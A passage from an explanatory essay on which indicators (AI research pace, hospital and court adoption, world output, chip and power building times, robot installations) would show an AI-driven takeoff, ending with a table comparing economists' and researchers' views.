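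Legal documents may be more informative than press statements. Cotra reports that Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling of progress plausibly due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold in July.

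### Why hospitals, courts and total output are poor early signs

A hospital might leave a much better diagnostic model unused for years, as most clinics did with the AI eye test. Fast adoption in hospitals would not necessarily indicate a takeoff either, since AI scribes spread quickly without one.

AI may let people file many more claims, but courts have a fixed number of judges and have to give each side time to reply, so judgments would take as long as before, or longer. The extra claims would show only that drafting had become easy, which happened well before November 2026.

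If AI sped up only research, total output would barely change. Suppose AI companies do research worth $60 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion. If the value of that research doubled, output would rise by 0.2%, and statisticians often revise early growth figures by more than that. Output could also rise without any such speedup. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, and the construction counts as output even if the AI inside turns out to be useless.

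These figures would become informative after several years. If research had kept accelerating while hospitals and total output stayed the same, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view and against the capability explanation.

### Chips, power, robots and factories

A takeoff that began in software could continue for a while on existing chips. AI might then design better chips for existing factories to make, and later help build more factories. Davidson and colleagues at Forethought distinguish these stages because each is slower than the last. A company can copy new software in minutes, but a chip factory takes years to build.

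Shorter building times would be better evidence of an AI takeoff than growing demand for chips and power. If companies began to finish power stations or chip factories in months instead of years, AI would probably have removed obstacles in planning, engineering or construction. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the International Energy Agency. A large increase would fit a takeoff, but it would also fit an ordinary investment boom or a bubble, since investors might only be betting on a takeoff.

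Robot installations would show whether AI had moved beyond computers into physical work. Factories installed about 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Annual installations had been roughly level since 2021, so a sustained rise would stand out. In Forethought's account of an industrial takeoff, AI first directs human workers, who can start without new machines, and robots gradually replace them. Growth could become very fast once robots did most of the work of building more robots.

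### Signs to watch

No single figure would show which view is right. If Davidson's is, the figures in the first three rows of the table should rise well before the others, whereas if Erdil and Barnett's is, AI use and the number of robots should rise at about the same time.

| What is measured | Who publishes it | Which view it would favour | Recent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of improvement in Anthropic's models, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | METR | Davidson, if it keeps rising | 1.9 times (October 2026) |
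| Efficiency of the best model at running experiments, compared with experts | Jaffe and Sherburn | Davidson, if it keeps doubling and final results also speed up | 2.3 times (October 2026) |
| Agreement with experienced researchers on which proposal is better | Baig and colleagues | Davidson, if AI matches people | 60%, against 77% for people (August 2026) |
| Revenue growth of leading AI companies | Todd | Christiano, if it spreads to the wider economy | Eightfold annual rate (part of 2026) |
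| Growth in world output | International Monetary Fund | Christiano, if it nears 19% before the most powerful systems; Yudkowsky, if it doesn't | About 3% a year |
| Share of US businesses using AI | Census Bureau | Erdil and Barnett, if slow sectors catch up and output rises | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Share of prescribers who use AI to prescribe | Bick and colleagues | Yudkowsky, if it stays low while models improve | 5% (surveys to May 2026) |
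| Industrial robots installed in a year | International Federation of Robotics | Erdil and Barnett, if it rises along with AI research; Davidson, if it rises later | 542,000 (2024) |
| Electricity used by data centres | International Energy Agency | None by itself | 415 terawatt-hours (2024) |
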